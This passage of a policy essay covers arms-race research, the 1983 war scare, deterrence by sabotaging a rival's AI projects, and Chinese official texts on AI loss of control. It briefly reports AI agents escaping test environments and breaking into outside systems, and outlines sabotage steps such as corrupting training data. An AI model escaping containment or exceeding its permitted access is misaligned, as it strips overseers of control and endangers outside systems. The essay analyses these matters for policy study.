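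Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both Wallace's cases and his index of arms races. Wallace had split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, and these pairs made up most of his wars. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the wider war had been going on for years. The index, which multiplied the two states' growth rates in military spending, could also count a one-sided build-up as a race. If one state's spending grew by 40 per cent and the other's by 3, the product would be 120, higher than the 100 for two states that each grew by 10 per cent. When Diehl counted major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 again, the difference in how often disputes with and without a race escalated to war was small enough to be due to chance.

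Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by testing several measures of arms races against several lists of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant whichever measure and list she used. Leaving out the disputed world war cases made little difference. In the test shown below, which used Diehl's measure, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed a race became wars, compared with about 6 expected if races and wars were unrelated.

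| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample also found that in many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful, the two countries were at war with each other within five years. So a government that pressed its rival and got through one dispute safely could be wrong to conclude that the pressure was harmless.

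All three studies began with disputes, so they left out any arms race that deterred both sides from starting one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, corrected for this by identifying races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign of deterrence. This is the best statistical evidence against the idea that arming keeps the peace.

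A correlation between arms races and wars doesn't prove that races cause wars, because hostility could cause both. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 200 hostile pairs of states race, and so do 20 of 200 calm pairs. A quarter of the hostile pairs and a twentieth of the calm ones go to war, whether they race or not. War then follows 26 of the 120 races (22 per cent), but only 34 of the 280 pairs that don't race go to war (12 per cent). Races look nearly twice as dangerous although they have no effect. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests that could separate a direct link from an indirect or false one. Gibler and colleagues tried to do this by modelling disputes and wars separately, but although they compared only rivals, some rivals may be more hostile than others. Nioutsikos objects that labelling two states as rivals does not explain how their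 rivalry turns military build-ups into a race.

Some strategists think the danger is arming too little. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, argues that every war after a build-up happened because the attacked side was weak, and that American caution would tempt China to seize Taiwan. The first claim is hard to test, because almost any state can look weak after it has been attacked. Gibler and colleagues' results count against it as a general rule, but they don't show what would deter China from seizing Taiwan.

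These studies are useful for judging one kind of steering failure, in which both sides sharply increase military spending. They measure growth in total spending, so a rival that moved money from autonomous agents to narrower tools would not be in an arms race by their definitions. A rival that more than doubled its budget in alarm probably would be, if the initiator then did the same. Even so, about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race in Sample's test did not become wars. Most of the years in the data also predate nuclear weapons, which have given major powers a much stronger reason to avoid fighting each other.

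### The war scare of 1983

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Officers in Western capitals had to report signs such as lights on late in government buildings and unusual blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them.

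American pressure added to Soviet leaders' worries. US ships and aircraft had been probing Soviet defences, partly to unsettle Soviet commanders. By autumn 1983 Reagan had announced his missile defence plan, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. That November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, learned of the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response.

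Analysts disagree about how close this came to war. US intelligence analysts judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not thought war was imminent. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the secret files, found that judgment overconfident, and concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles, drawing on Eastern bloc archives, argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders had not feared an attack during the exercise. The alerts fit either view, because careful commanders might raise readiness during any large enemy exercise.

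Even if Miles is right about November, the Soviet Union had spent two years looking for signs of an attack that nobody was planning, and had encouraged its officers to find them. An intelligence service ordered to look for sabotage of its country's AI could treat every failed training run as evidence of it. The initiator might not notice the alarm it had caused. American officials learned how worried some Soviets were partly because Gordievsky told the British.

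### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his two co-authors, both technology executives, think fear of sabotage could help keep the peace. They argue that no great power could tolerate a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would hesitate to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

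They describe a ladder of escalation. A state could start by spying on developers, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyber attacks on data centres or their power supply, then missile strikes, which they think would probably be unnecessary. A state could bury its data centres for protection, but construction could take three to five times as long, and this would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. To keep the standoff stable, they want each side to know the other's escalation ladder, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

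MAIM would only deter, but a threat aimed at one kind of AI could also steer rivals toward another. Suppose that agents are worth 100 to a rival and a more controllable approach is worth 90. If the rival expects a 30 per cent chance of losing the agents to sabotage, their value falls to 70 and it prefers the controllable approach. If saboteurs can't tell the two apart, both face the same risk, so their values fall to 70 and 63 and the rival prefers agents again. The threat therefore steers the rival only if the inspections can distinguish the two approaches, and Vaynman and Volpe's argument suggests that states would resist those inspections.

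Mueller also argues that threats may fail to deter sabotage, because a government may not believe that its rival would risk a larger war over a small or ambiguous act, or may hope to carry out the sabotage without being traced. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in cyber attacks that leave few signs, because these cause less diplomatic trouble. But a developer who thinks a training run failed through bad luck learns nothing about the danger of starting another. Conversely, when Claude models broke into outside systems during misconfigured tests, a foreign victim could easily have mistaken the accident for an attack.

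Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind in the AI race. If both sides wreck each other's most advanced project, the leader loses more, so the follower may welcome the exchange. The leader would then have to threaten something worse, which brings back the risk of a larger war. Mueller mentions that a state could make such threats more credible by placing its AI facilities near civilians, since an attack on them would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing facilities away from civilians to protect cities, so a government would have to choose between a more credible threat and fewer deaths if deterrence failed.

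Fearon doubts the premise that very advanced AI could reliably find and destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons, because the opponent could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and disconnect them from networks. Nobody could realistically rehearse such an attack either. If he is right, a nuclear power would have less reason to sabotage a rival's AI, because losing the race would not mean being conquered. Fearon makes a good case that leaders should be less afraid, but Mueller is right that they will act on what they believe. Chinese leaders might also not want to stop American progress, since they could let American companies go first and copy what works.

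### Showing restraint

A leading state could try to make its rivals less afraid of losing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Adversaries who expected to be trampled might attack first. They might also develop AI more recklessly to keep up, which would defeat the purpose of steering them toward safer AI.

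Such a promise is hard to believe. Powerful AI might make the United States so strong that today's penalties would no longer restrain it. Its intentions could also change if new officials took over or if power changed the views of current ones.

Making a sacrifice to signal peaceful intentions doesn't solve this. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 20 to a peaceful United States, and the same 20 to an aggressive one, plus 100 from dominating its rivals later. The aggressive one would make any sacrifice that the peaceful one would, so China couldn't tell which it was facing. A penalty for breaking the promise would be more convincing, but in this example it would have to exceed 100. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large once the country no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

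Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could create a larger penalty for breaking its word by housing many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. They think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to this today. A state with powerful AI might also take the chips back by force, or be so rich that losing them wouldn't matter to it.

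The government could take smaller steps sooner. It could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and limit the secrecy around weapons developed with AI. Patell and Guest expect no single step to be enough, though several together might be. They warn that new rules for such weapons could be taken as a sign that the weapons are nearly ready, and so cause the alarm the rules were meant to prevent.

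Small acts of restraint can help because an adversary doesn't need complete reassurance to decide against war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI could give a country the power to dominate others, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use that power. Together these imply a 10 per cent chance of being dominated. If the leaders count being dominated as a loss of 100, their expected loss is 10, so a preventive war that would remove the danger at a loss of 7 looks better. Halving their suspicion of American intentions reduces the expected loss to 5, and war looks worse. But if they were certain that the United States was about to gain such power, the same reassurance would reduce the expected loss only from 40 to 20, and war would still look better. Restraint is therefore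 more useful early, while much is still uncertain.

Restraint and steering can conflict. A model that respects foreign sovereignty should refuse to hijack a foreign government's agents, so an initiator that wanted to keep that option would have to exempt some of its models from the rule against it. A rival that learned of the exemption would have less reason to trust the rule. Companies can also undo a government's reassurance. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to the power of the American state. A company that showed off its agents to impress investors might alarm a foreign army even if no official had decided to do so.

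### If a rival discovers covert steering

A state might prefer to steer a rival's AI investment secretly, because a rival that doesn't know about the pressure can't resent it, but secrecy also adds to uncertainty. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, considers a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities and intentions the main danger before AGI arrives. Miles Brundage argues in his chapter that the danger comes from speed, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. If both have a point, covert steering worsens the danger Kreps describes, while open pressure risks worsening the one Brundage describes.

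Mueller advises governments against secret preventive action against a serious adversary unless they are sure it is worthwhile and are ready for the consequences of exposure. He adds that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences believe actions over words when the two conflict. Exposed sabotage or lies would therefore discredit a state's honest offers of help.

Exposure of a covert operation doesn't always rule out a later agreement. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer program that had sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Five years later Iran signed a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers. That agreement relied on inspectors, so it required little trust between Iran and the United States. AI agreements would probably have to rely more on trust, because inspections are harder to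 arrange without exposing secrets. A discovered operation could therefore do them more damage.

The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 would be especially vulnerable to distrust after sabotage, because its value depends on each side believing the other's warnings. If China had recently discovered American sabotage, its officials might suspect that a true warning about an escaped agent was a trick to make them shut down their own systems. American officials would have the same suspicion if the roles were reversed.

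The people negotiating a safety agreement might not know about a covert operation that could wreck it. American law normally requires the president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but Patell and Guest describe exceptions that could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Similar secrecy let the American deception about biological weapons continue for too long. An initiator could reduce the risk to an agreement by using only measures it would be willing to admit to. China would have much less reason to complain if it learned that the United States had repaired its own networks partly to make foreign agents less useful than if it found that American agents had been ruining Chinese training runs.

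## Chinese texts and research as evidence of demand for controllable AI

An initiator that uses only measures it would admit to has to work with what its rival already wants. Chinese leaders have said repeatedly that people must keep control of AI, and since 2024 their regulators have written that aim into safety frameworks and guidelines. They have their own reasons, including fear of foreign hackers and of losing political control. But they also want AI in every industry soon, reject calls to slow down, and suspect that Americans who talk about safety want to hold China back. Another state could probably strengthen Chinese demand for controllable AI, but far more by answering Chinese requests for help than by applying pressure.

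### Official warnings about losing control

In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, oversaw an AI safety framework that raised the possibility of AI escaping human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the scenario, in which a future system obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. A year after the first version, the regulator released a longer one that warned that an AI's intelligence might leap suddenly and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

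In April 2025, between the two versions, Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he asked officials to speed up work on AI laws, set up systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ensure "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". These remarks fill one paragraph of the official summary, and most of the rest is about catching up in chips and software, training talented people and putting AI to use. Xi seems to have treated safety as a condition of rapid development rather than a reason to limit it.

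He was more direct at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he said AI should always remain under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him calling for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, collected such statements to show that China would cooperate, so its selection is deliberately one-sided.

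Qing Yuan gave the bluntest warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Advanced agents, Qing Yuan added, already show signs of continuous self-improvement, which makes their abilities hard to predict with ordinary tests.

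According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay also doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan wants red lines, monitoring and emergency plans, but also room for companies to experiment. Eleven days later, the journal's website published an extract that repeated the warning about human survival in full, so the editors evidently stood by it.

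China's planning agency has made the most practical promises. On 3 November, its official Wang Ruomeng said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities themselves. They would also get transition periods, help with compliance, and trial schemes with more room for error. China still has no single national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Until the government publishes the standards, it is unclear whether developers will have to prove, for example, that people can stop their agents.

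According to Sina, Wang said the year's AI safety incidents around the world showed that no country could solve the problem alone. Phoenix's account named the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. American incidents have become an argument for regulation in China, though no American official planned this. The incidents can't have prompted the legislation, because Xi had already asked for it in April 2025.

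A government can easily publish warnings like these, whether or not it would give up anything for safety. These are more convincing because they come from Xi, two government agencies and the Party's main journal, and because some are instructions to Chinese officials and companies. They are good evidence that Chinese leaders worry about controlling AI, but weak evidence of what they would give up for it.

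### What "controllable" can mean

Xi used "controllable" in two senses in the same speech. He called for an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) system of AI hardware and software, meaning chips and programs whose supply foreigners cannot cut off. He also asked for AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable, which concerns how the technology behaves. That could mean that operators can stop it, or that it says nothing the Party forbids.

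Chinese leaders care a great deal about political control. In November 2025 Xi led a Politburo session on governing the internet. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) and judged that Xi saw AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, seems more worried. According to a summary on the financial site 金融界, he listed six risks from AI in a September 2026 essay and put political security first, because hostile groups could cheaply mass-produce rumours and fake videos. Thorbecke (2026) observed in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the essay did not mention human extinction.

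An AI system can be controllable in one of these senses and dangerous in another. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Meaning of "controllable" | What officials want | A system that would qualify but still be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Free of foreign suppliers | Chinese chips and software | An agent trained on Chinese chips that resists shutdown |
| Politically obedient | No output that undermines the Party | An agent that avoids forbidden topics but breaks into other networks |
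| Under human control | Operators who can correct and stop the system | A weapon that obeys every order |

Some of the work needed for political control of AI also helps keep it under human control. A government that already makes companies test chatbots before release, keep records and withdraw bad models could extend those duties to agents. But a filter that looks for forbidden words won't catch an agent that misuses a password. Training a model to avoid true statements on sensitive subjects may also make it less honest, and some safety methods, such as Scientist AI, depend on honesty.

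A state that misread "controllable" in Chinese texts could strengthen the wrong demand. For example, threatening China's chip supply gives Chinese officials another reason to want Chinese chips, but no added reason to want agents that people can stop.

Chen's essay gives an initiator a better opening. He warned that open-source agent tools such as "lobster", which became very popular in China in the first half of 2026, have structural flaws that could let outsiders take over a user's device permissions. An initiator would hope to create much the same fear by demonstrating that it can hijack agents. Chen's warning suggests that at least one powerful ministry would be receptive.

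However, Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in cyber conflict that endangers China's critical infrastructure. He wrote that whoever uses algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely will control the battlefield. After an American demonstration, he might support both tighter limits on agents in government offices and more spending on agents for the army and intelligence services.

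### What the laboratories do

China's rules for agents are more specific than its leaders' speeches. The Straits Times describes joint guidelines from May 2026 that require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and under them users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. A developer that took the guidelines seriously would move toward the tools with human approval that Aguirre recommends. But Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments without requiring them to, so a company may be able to avoid scrutiny.

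In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and be more open about safety. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, including those that could lead to loss of control. These steps show that Chinese developers know the methods, but publishing test results is harder than making commitments.

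The best-known failure of control in a Chinese model occurred in August 2026, when Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, got past the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, so foreign testers don't need its permission to examine it. Open weights also helped Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, analyse a July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents. It used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

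Chinese companies compete mainly on ability. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, praises Kimi K3 for ranking fourth of 189 models in one comparison and first in a coding test. It also praises Zhipu's GLM-5.3 for scoring 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. None of these results measures whether people can stop or correct the models, and skill at finding vulnerabilities would make an escaped agent more dangerous.

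Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, "a very plain idea". These companies are therefore interested in something close to what *Qiushi* warned about that same month. To jacquesthibs, they seem to have begun taking human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. Demand for controllable AI seems stronger among Chinese officials than in Chinese laboratories, so an initiator would have to rely on the officials to impose it on the laboratories.

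### Putting AI to work across the economy

China's emphasis on using AI throughout the economy might favour narrower systems. At the 2025 session, Xi called for AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications". *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the government's "AI Plus" programme as a national strategy for spreading AI through industry, research, government and daily life. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the session, noted that after ChatGPT appeared, the government improved access to data and computing power nationwide instead of concentrating key resources on a few chosen AGI developers.

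Many industrial uses don't need a general agent. A mine manager who wants early warning of a roof collapse needs a system that reads sensors accurately and alerts the right person. The manager would lose little if that system couldn't also write software or negotiate with suppliers. A country with many such customers would spend more on dependable tools, even if few of them thought about superintelligence.

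But the programme doesn't favour tools over agents. The government's 2025 plan set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. It also covers automated research and engineering, where general agents may be most valuable and hardest to supervise. If it succeeds, many organisations with little experience of AI will run agents, and each could give its agents too much access.

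Those organisations would also lose money when an agent misbehaves, so they have a practical reason to want agents they can interrupt. A foreign state could help them by publishing a good method for safely stopping an industrial agent halfway through a task. As with other gifts of safety technology, the method might also lead more factories to buy agents.

### Scientists who doubt large language models

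Some prominent Chinese scientists don't think that large language models, which power most current AI agents, will lead to general intelligence. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by William Hannas and colleagues at CSET, collects their complaints about high costs, heavy electricity use, invented facts and weak reasoning. Hannas and colleagues concluded that China was investing in language models while also supporting other routes to general intelligence, including designs inspired by the brain. American companies had staked much more on language models alone.

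Interest in other routes continues. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *2025 Annual Overview & Action Recommendations* (2025) reviews the year's technical progress under a heading about AI's advance into the physical world and the "Multi-Path Exploration of AGI". An initiator might encourage this work because it could draw money and talent away from language-model agents. That would make China's AI safer only if the alternatives are safer, and their supporters mostly chose them because they expect better performance.

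Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants AI to learn from small amounts of data and act on values of its own. In 2024 his institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual child who will straighten a crooked picture or wipe up spilled milk without being told to. This is nearly the opposite of Bengio's Scientist AI, which would have no goals. Zhu's approach has one advantage for control, because engineers can inspect and change values they have written down, whereas a language model may pick up goals in training that nobody specified. But a system that chooses its own tasks needs more supervision than one that waits for a request. Its designers also have to foresee what a value such as tidiness will lead it to do in a hospital or a power station.

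Designs based on the brain could be harder to monitor. They might not write out their reasoning in words, and developers would then lose their easiest current way to notice a bad plan. If these systems also needed less computing power, foreign governments would learn less from counting chips and data centres, and limits on computing power would be less effective.

A robot or other embodied system is in one place, and someone nearby can cut its power. It can't copy its body over the internet as an agent can copy its files. But it can injure people, and a company can install the same faulty software in thousands of robots at once.

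Zeng Yi works on both alternative AI designs and safety. He studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper published a conversation with him about superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*. Foreign researchers could achieve more by working with scientists like him on ways to interrupt, inspect and correct any AI system than by promoting one design over another.

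Chinese doubts about large language models also have less influence on companies and investors than they did when Hannas and colleagues wrote. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have since used these models to come close to the leading American companies, and investors are unlikely to abandon a method that works so well. Scientists who favour the alternatives may keep their state funding, but they probably can't turn China's largest developers away from agents.

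### Why American safety advice looks like containment

Chinese officials can believe both that AI might escape human control and that foreign safety proposals are a trap. In September, an official of the internet regulator listed five main risks from AI, including both extreme loss of control and "technological hegemony" (钛媒体, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). Chen Yixin's six risks also include foreign technology restrictions that governments justify on national security grounds. The *Qiushi* essay that warns about human survival also attacks export controls and exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations.

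American proposals have given them grounds for this suspicion. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei used his essay on slowing AI to ask Washington to keep chips from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. According to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Amodei also wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing the American lead. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages.

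Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported the combination that an initiator has to expect, in which Beijing takes AI's risks seriously and still refuses American advice. A little arithmetic shows how suspicion can defeat a useful proposal. Suppose a control method would be worth 10 to China if the offer is honest, but would cost it 30 if the offer is a trick to slow it down. If *p* is the chance that Chinese officials give to a trick, they should accept only when

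10(1 − *p*) > 30*p*,

which means that *p* must be below 25 per cent. At 10 per cent the offer has an expected value of 6. At 40 per cent it has an expected value of −6, although the method itself is no worse.

A visible campaign to steer China would raise *p* and could turn Chinese officials against proposals they would otherwise have liked. It could also harm Chinese supporters of the same ideas. For example, an engineer who had argued for years that every agent needs an off switch might have to explain why the US government agreed.

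An initiator may find it easier to limit the harm a trick could do to China than to persuade Chinese officials that it isn't planning one. If it publishes the control method in full, and Chinese engineers can test it and remove it whenever they like, the possible loss might fall from 30 to 5. The limit on *p* would then rise to about 67 per cent, so officials should accept even if they think there is a 50 per cent chance of a trick. Openness can't limit the loss from a proposal to slow down in the same way, because a country that falls behind can't easily catch up.

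Chinese officials have asked for help that a state trying to steer China's AI investment could give. Wang wants countries to develop safety standards together and to coordinate vulnerability reports, warnings and emergency responses. Qing Yuan wants them to share open-source tools for recognising risks and tracing software flaws, and to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. A state that responded would strengthen a demand that Chinese officials had expressed themselves, through forums they prefer, such as the United Nations, but it would have little control over how China used the tools.

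A Chinese attempt to steer the United States would meet similar suspicion. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, writes that he often hears Americans argue that their country can't slow down because China won't. Chinese warnings about losing control suggest that Beijing may be more cautious than this argument assumes. But an American official who distrusts China could read the *Qiushi* essay as an attempt to frighten the United States into waiting, especially while Zhipu is trying to build a model that trains itself.

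## How AI investment has responded to a rival's displays and restrictions

Chinese officials have said what they want from AI, but a government's spending is better evidence of what it will do. Since 2016 the United States and China have each had several occasions to react to the other's achievements and restrictions. Hardly any of those achievements or restrictions were meant to make a rival's AI safer. They are natural experiments, events that nobody arranged as tests but that may still provide evidence about cause and effect. The evidence is rough because several things usually changed at once. In each case it matters whether the rival had planned its response before the event, and whether it changed how much AI it built or which kind.

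### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many writers have called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

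There is some direct evidence that a rival's AI displays can influence government investment. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* in July 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat by the Go program AlphaGo had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. In South Korea, the government announced an AI fund of about a trillion won two days after the match ended, apparently in response.

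But Chinese officials had been working on AI policy before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016. The State Council's "Internet Plus" guidelines of July 2015 already listed AI as a priority. The national five-year plan, which also mentions AI, won the legislature's approval the day after Lee's last game, too soon to be a response. In May 2016 the planning agency and other ministries issued a three-year plan for AI. The 2017 plan doesn't mention AlphaGo, but it does refer to the AI strategies of developed countries, and the White House had published a national AI research plan the previous October. AlphaGo's win over Lee probably led officials to make the 2017 plan larger or issue it sooner. Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have either effect, since officials must have been well into the drafting by then.

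AlphaGo was also a narrow system that played only one game, but the Chinese government responded with a broad plan that covered swarms, autonomous machines, human-machine teams and much more. A state that displays a successful tool may hope that its rival will copy it, but in this case the rival seems to have concluded that AI in general deserved more money. The plan did ask for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, so the Chinese government wanted this before the recent American arguments for it.

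### The Third Offset and "intelligentized" warfare

Unlike DeepMind, which had not set out to influence Chinese policy, the Pentagon was trying to impress China. In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for technology to offset the growing strength of China and Russia. His deputy, Robert Work, developed this into the Third Offset Strategy, named after two earlier efforts to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces, first with nuclear weapons and then with precision-guided ones. Work put AI and autonomy at the centre of the strategy, including software to advise commanders and drones to fight alongside crewed aircraft. He said the Pentagon would reveal some capabilities to deter rivals and conceal others for use in war, the choice Mahnken describes.

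Chinese military writers followed the strategy closely. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania found that they feared a widening gap between the two armed forces, and that AlphaGo's victory over Lee had prompted high-level military seminars. In October 2017 Xi told the Party congress to speed up the "intelligentized" (智能化) development of the armed forces, meaning their use of AI. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said intelligent warfare was on the horizon and accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority through new technology.

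The dates fit the idea that the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy encouraged China's, but they also fit other explanations. China's military strategy of May 2015 already described weapons as becoming smarter and increasingly unmanned. AlphaGo and the State Council's plan both came between Hagel's speech and Xi's, so nobody can separate their effects from those of the Third Offset. An army that was modernising quickly would probably have taken up AI anyway. The Third Offset most likely gave Chinese officers who already wanted AI a better argument for it.

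The effect, whatever its size, worked against safety. The Pentagon hoped to deter China, but the Chinese armed forces adopted the same technology, and no one has shown that they gave up anything more dangerous to fund it.

A similar pattern followed a display of dangerous abilities in 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing by showing how far AI could strengthen cyber attacks, and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) wrote in July that a Chinese developer had released a model in June that might match Mythos at cybersecurity. The alarm made the technology more attractive. All of these displays demonstrated power. Neither government has yet shown the other a more controllable system that did an important job better,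 so the record contains no example of how a rival would respond to one.

### What the chip controls were for

American restrictions on chips are the largest attempt by either the United States or China to change the other's AI. The Commerce Department introduced the main rules on 7 October 2022 to keep China from obtaining or making advanced chips and from building supercomputers. It cited military uses, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls were always mainly about advanced AI, with semiconductors as the means. None of these aims involved changing which kind of AI China built.

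The rules have changed often, partly because chip designers adapted to each version.

| Date | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on powerful chips with fast links to other chips, and on chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
| October 2023 | Limits based on computing power, whatever the links | Nvidia designed the H20, which was weaker at calculation but had fast memory |
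| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Huawei used stockpiled and smuggled memory |
| January 2025 | Licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies | The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May |
| April to August 2025 | The government stopped H20 sales, then allowed them again | Chinese buyers could not rely on the supply |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The government agreed to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case | A partial relaxation |

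The January 2025 U.S. rule on AI chip exports went furthest. Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes a 120-day grace period, stricter treatment for China and countries under embargo, and limits on training AI models overseas. China's commerce ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls and a violation of trade rules, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*.

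These reversals make it harder to measure the effect of any one rule. They also gave Chinese developers little reason to plan around a particular chip and good reason to want a supplier that Washington couldn't cut off.

### How much computing power China has

The controls have limited China's supply of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output would provide as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, while Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei would supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

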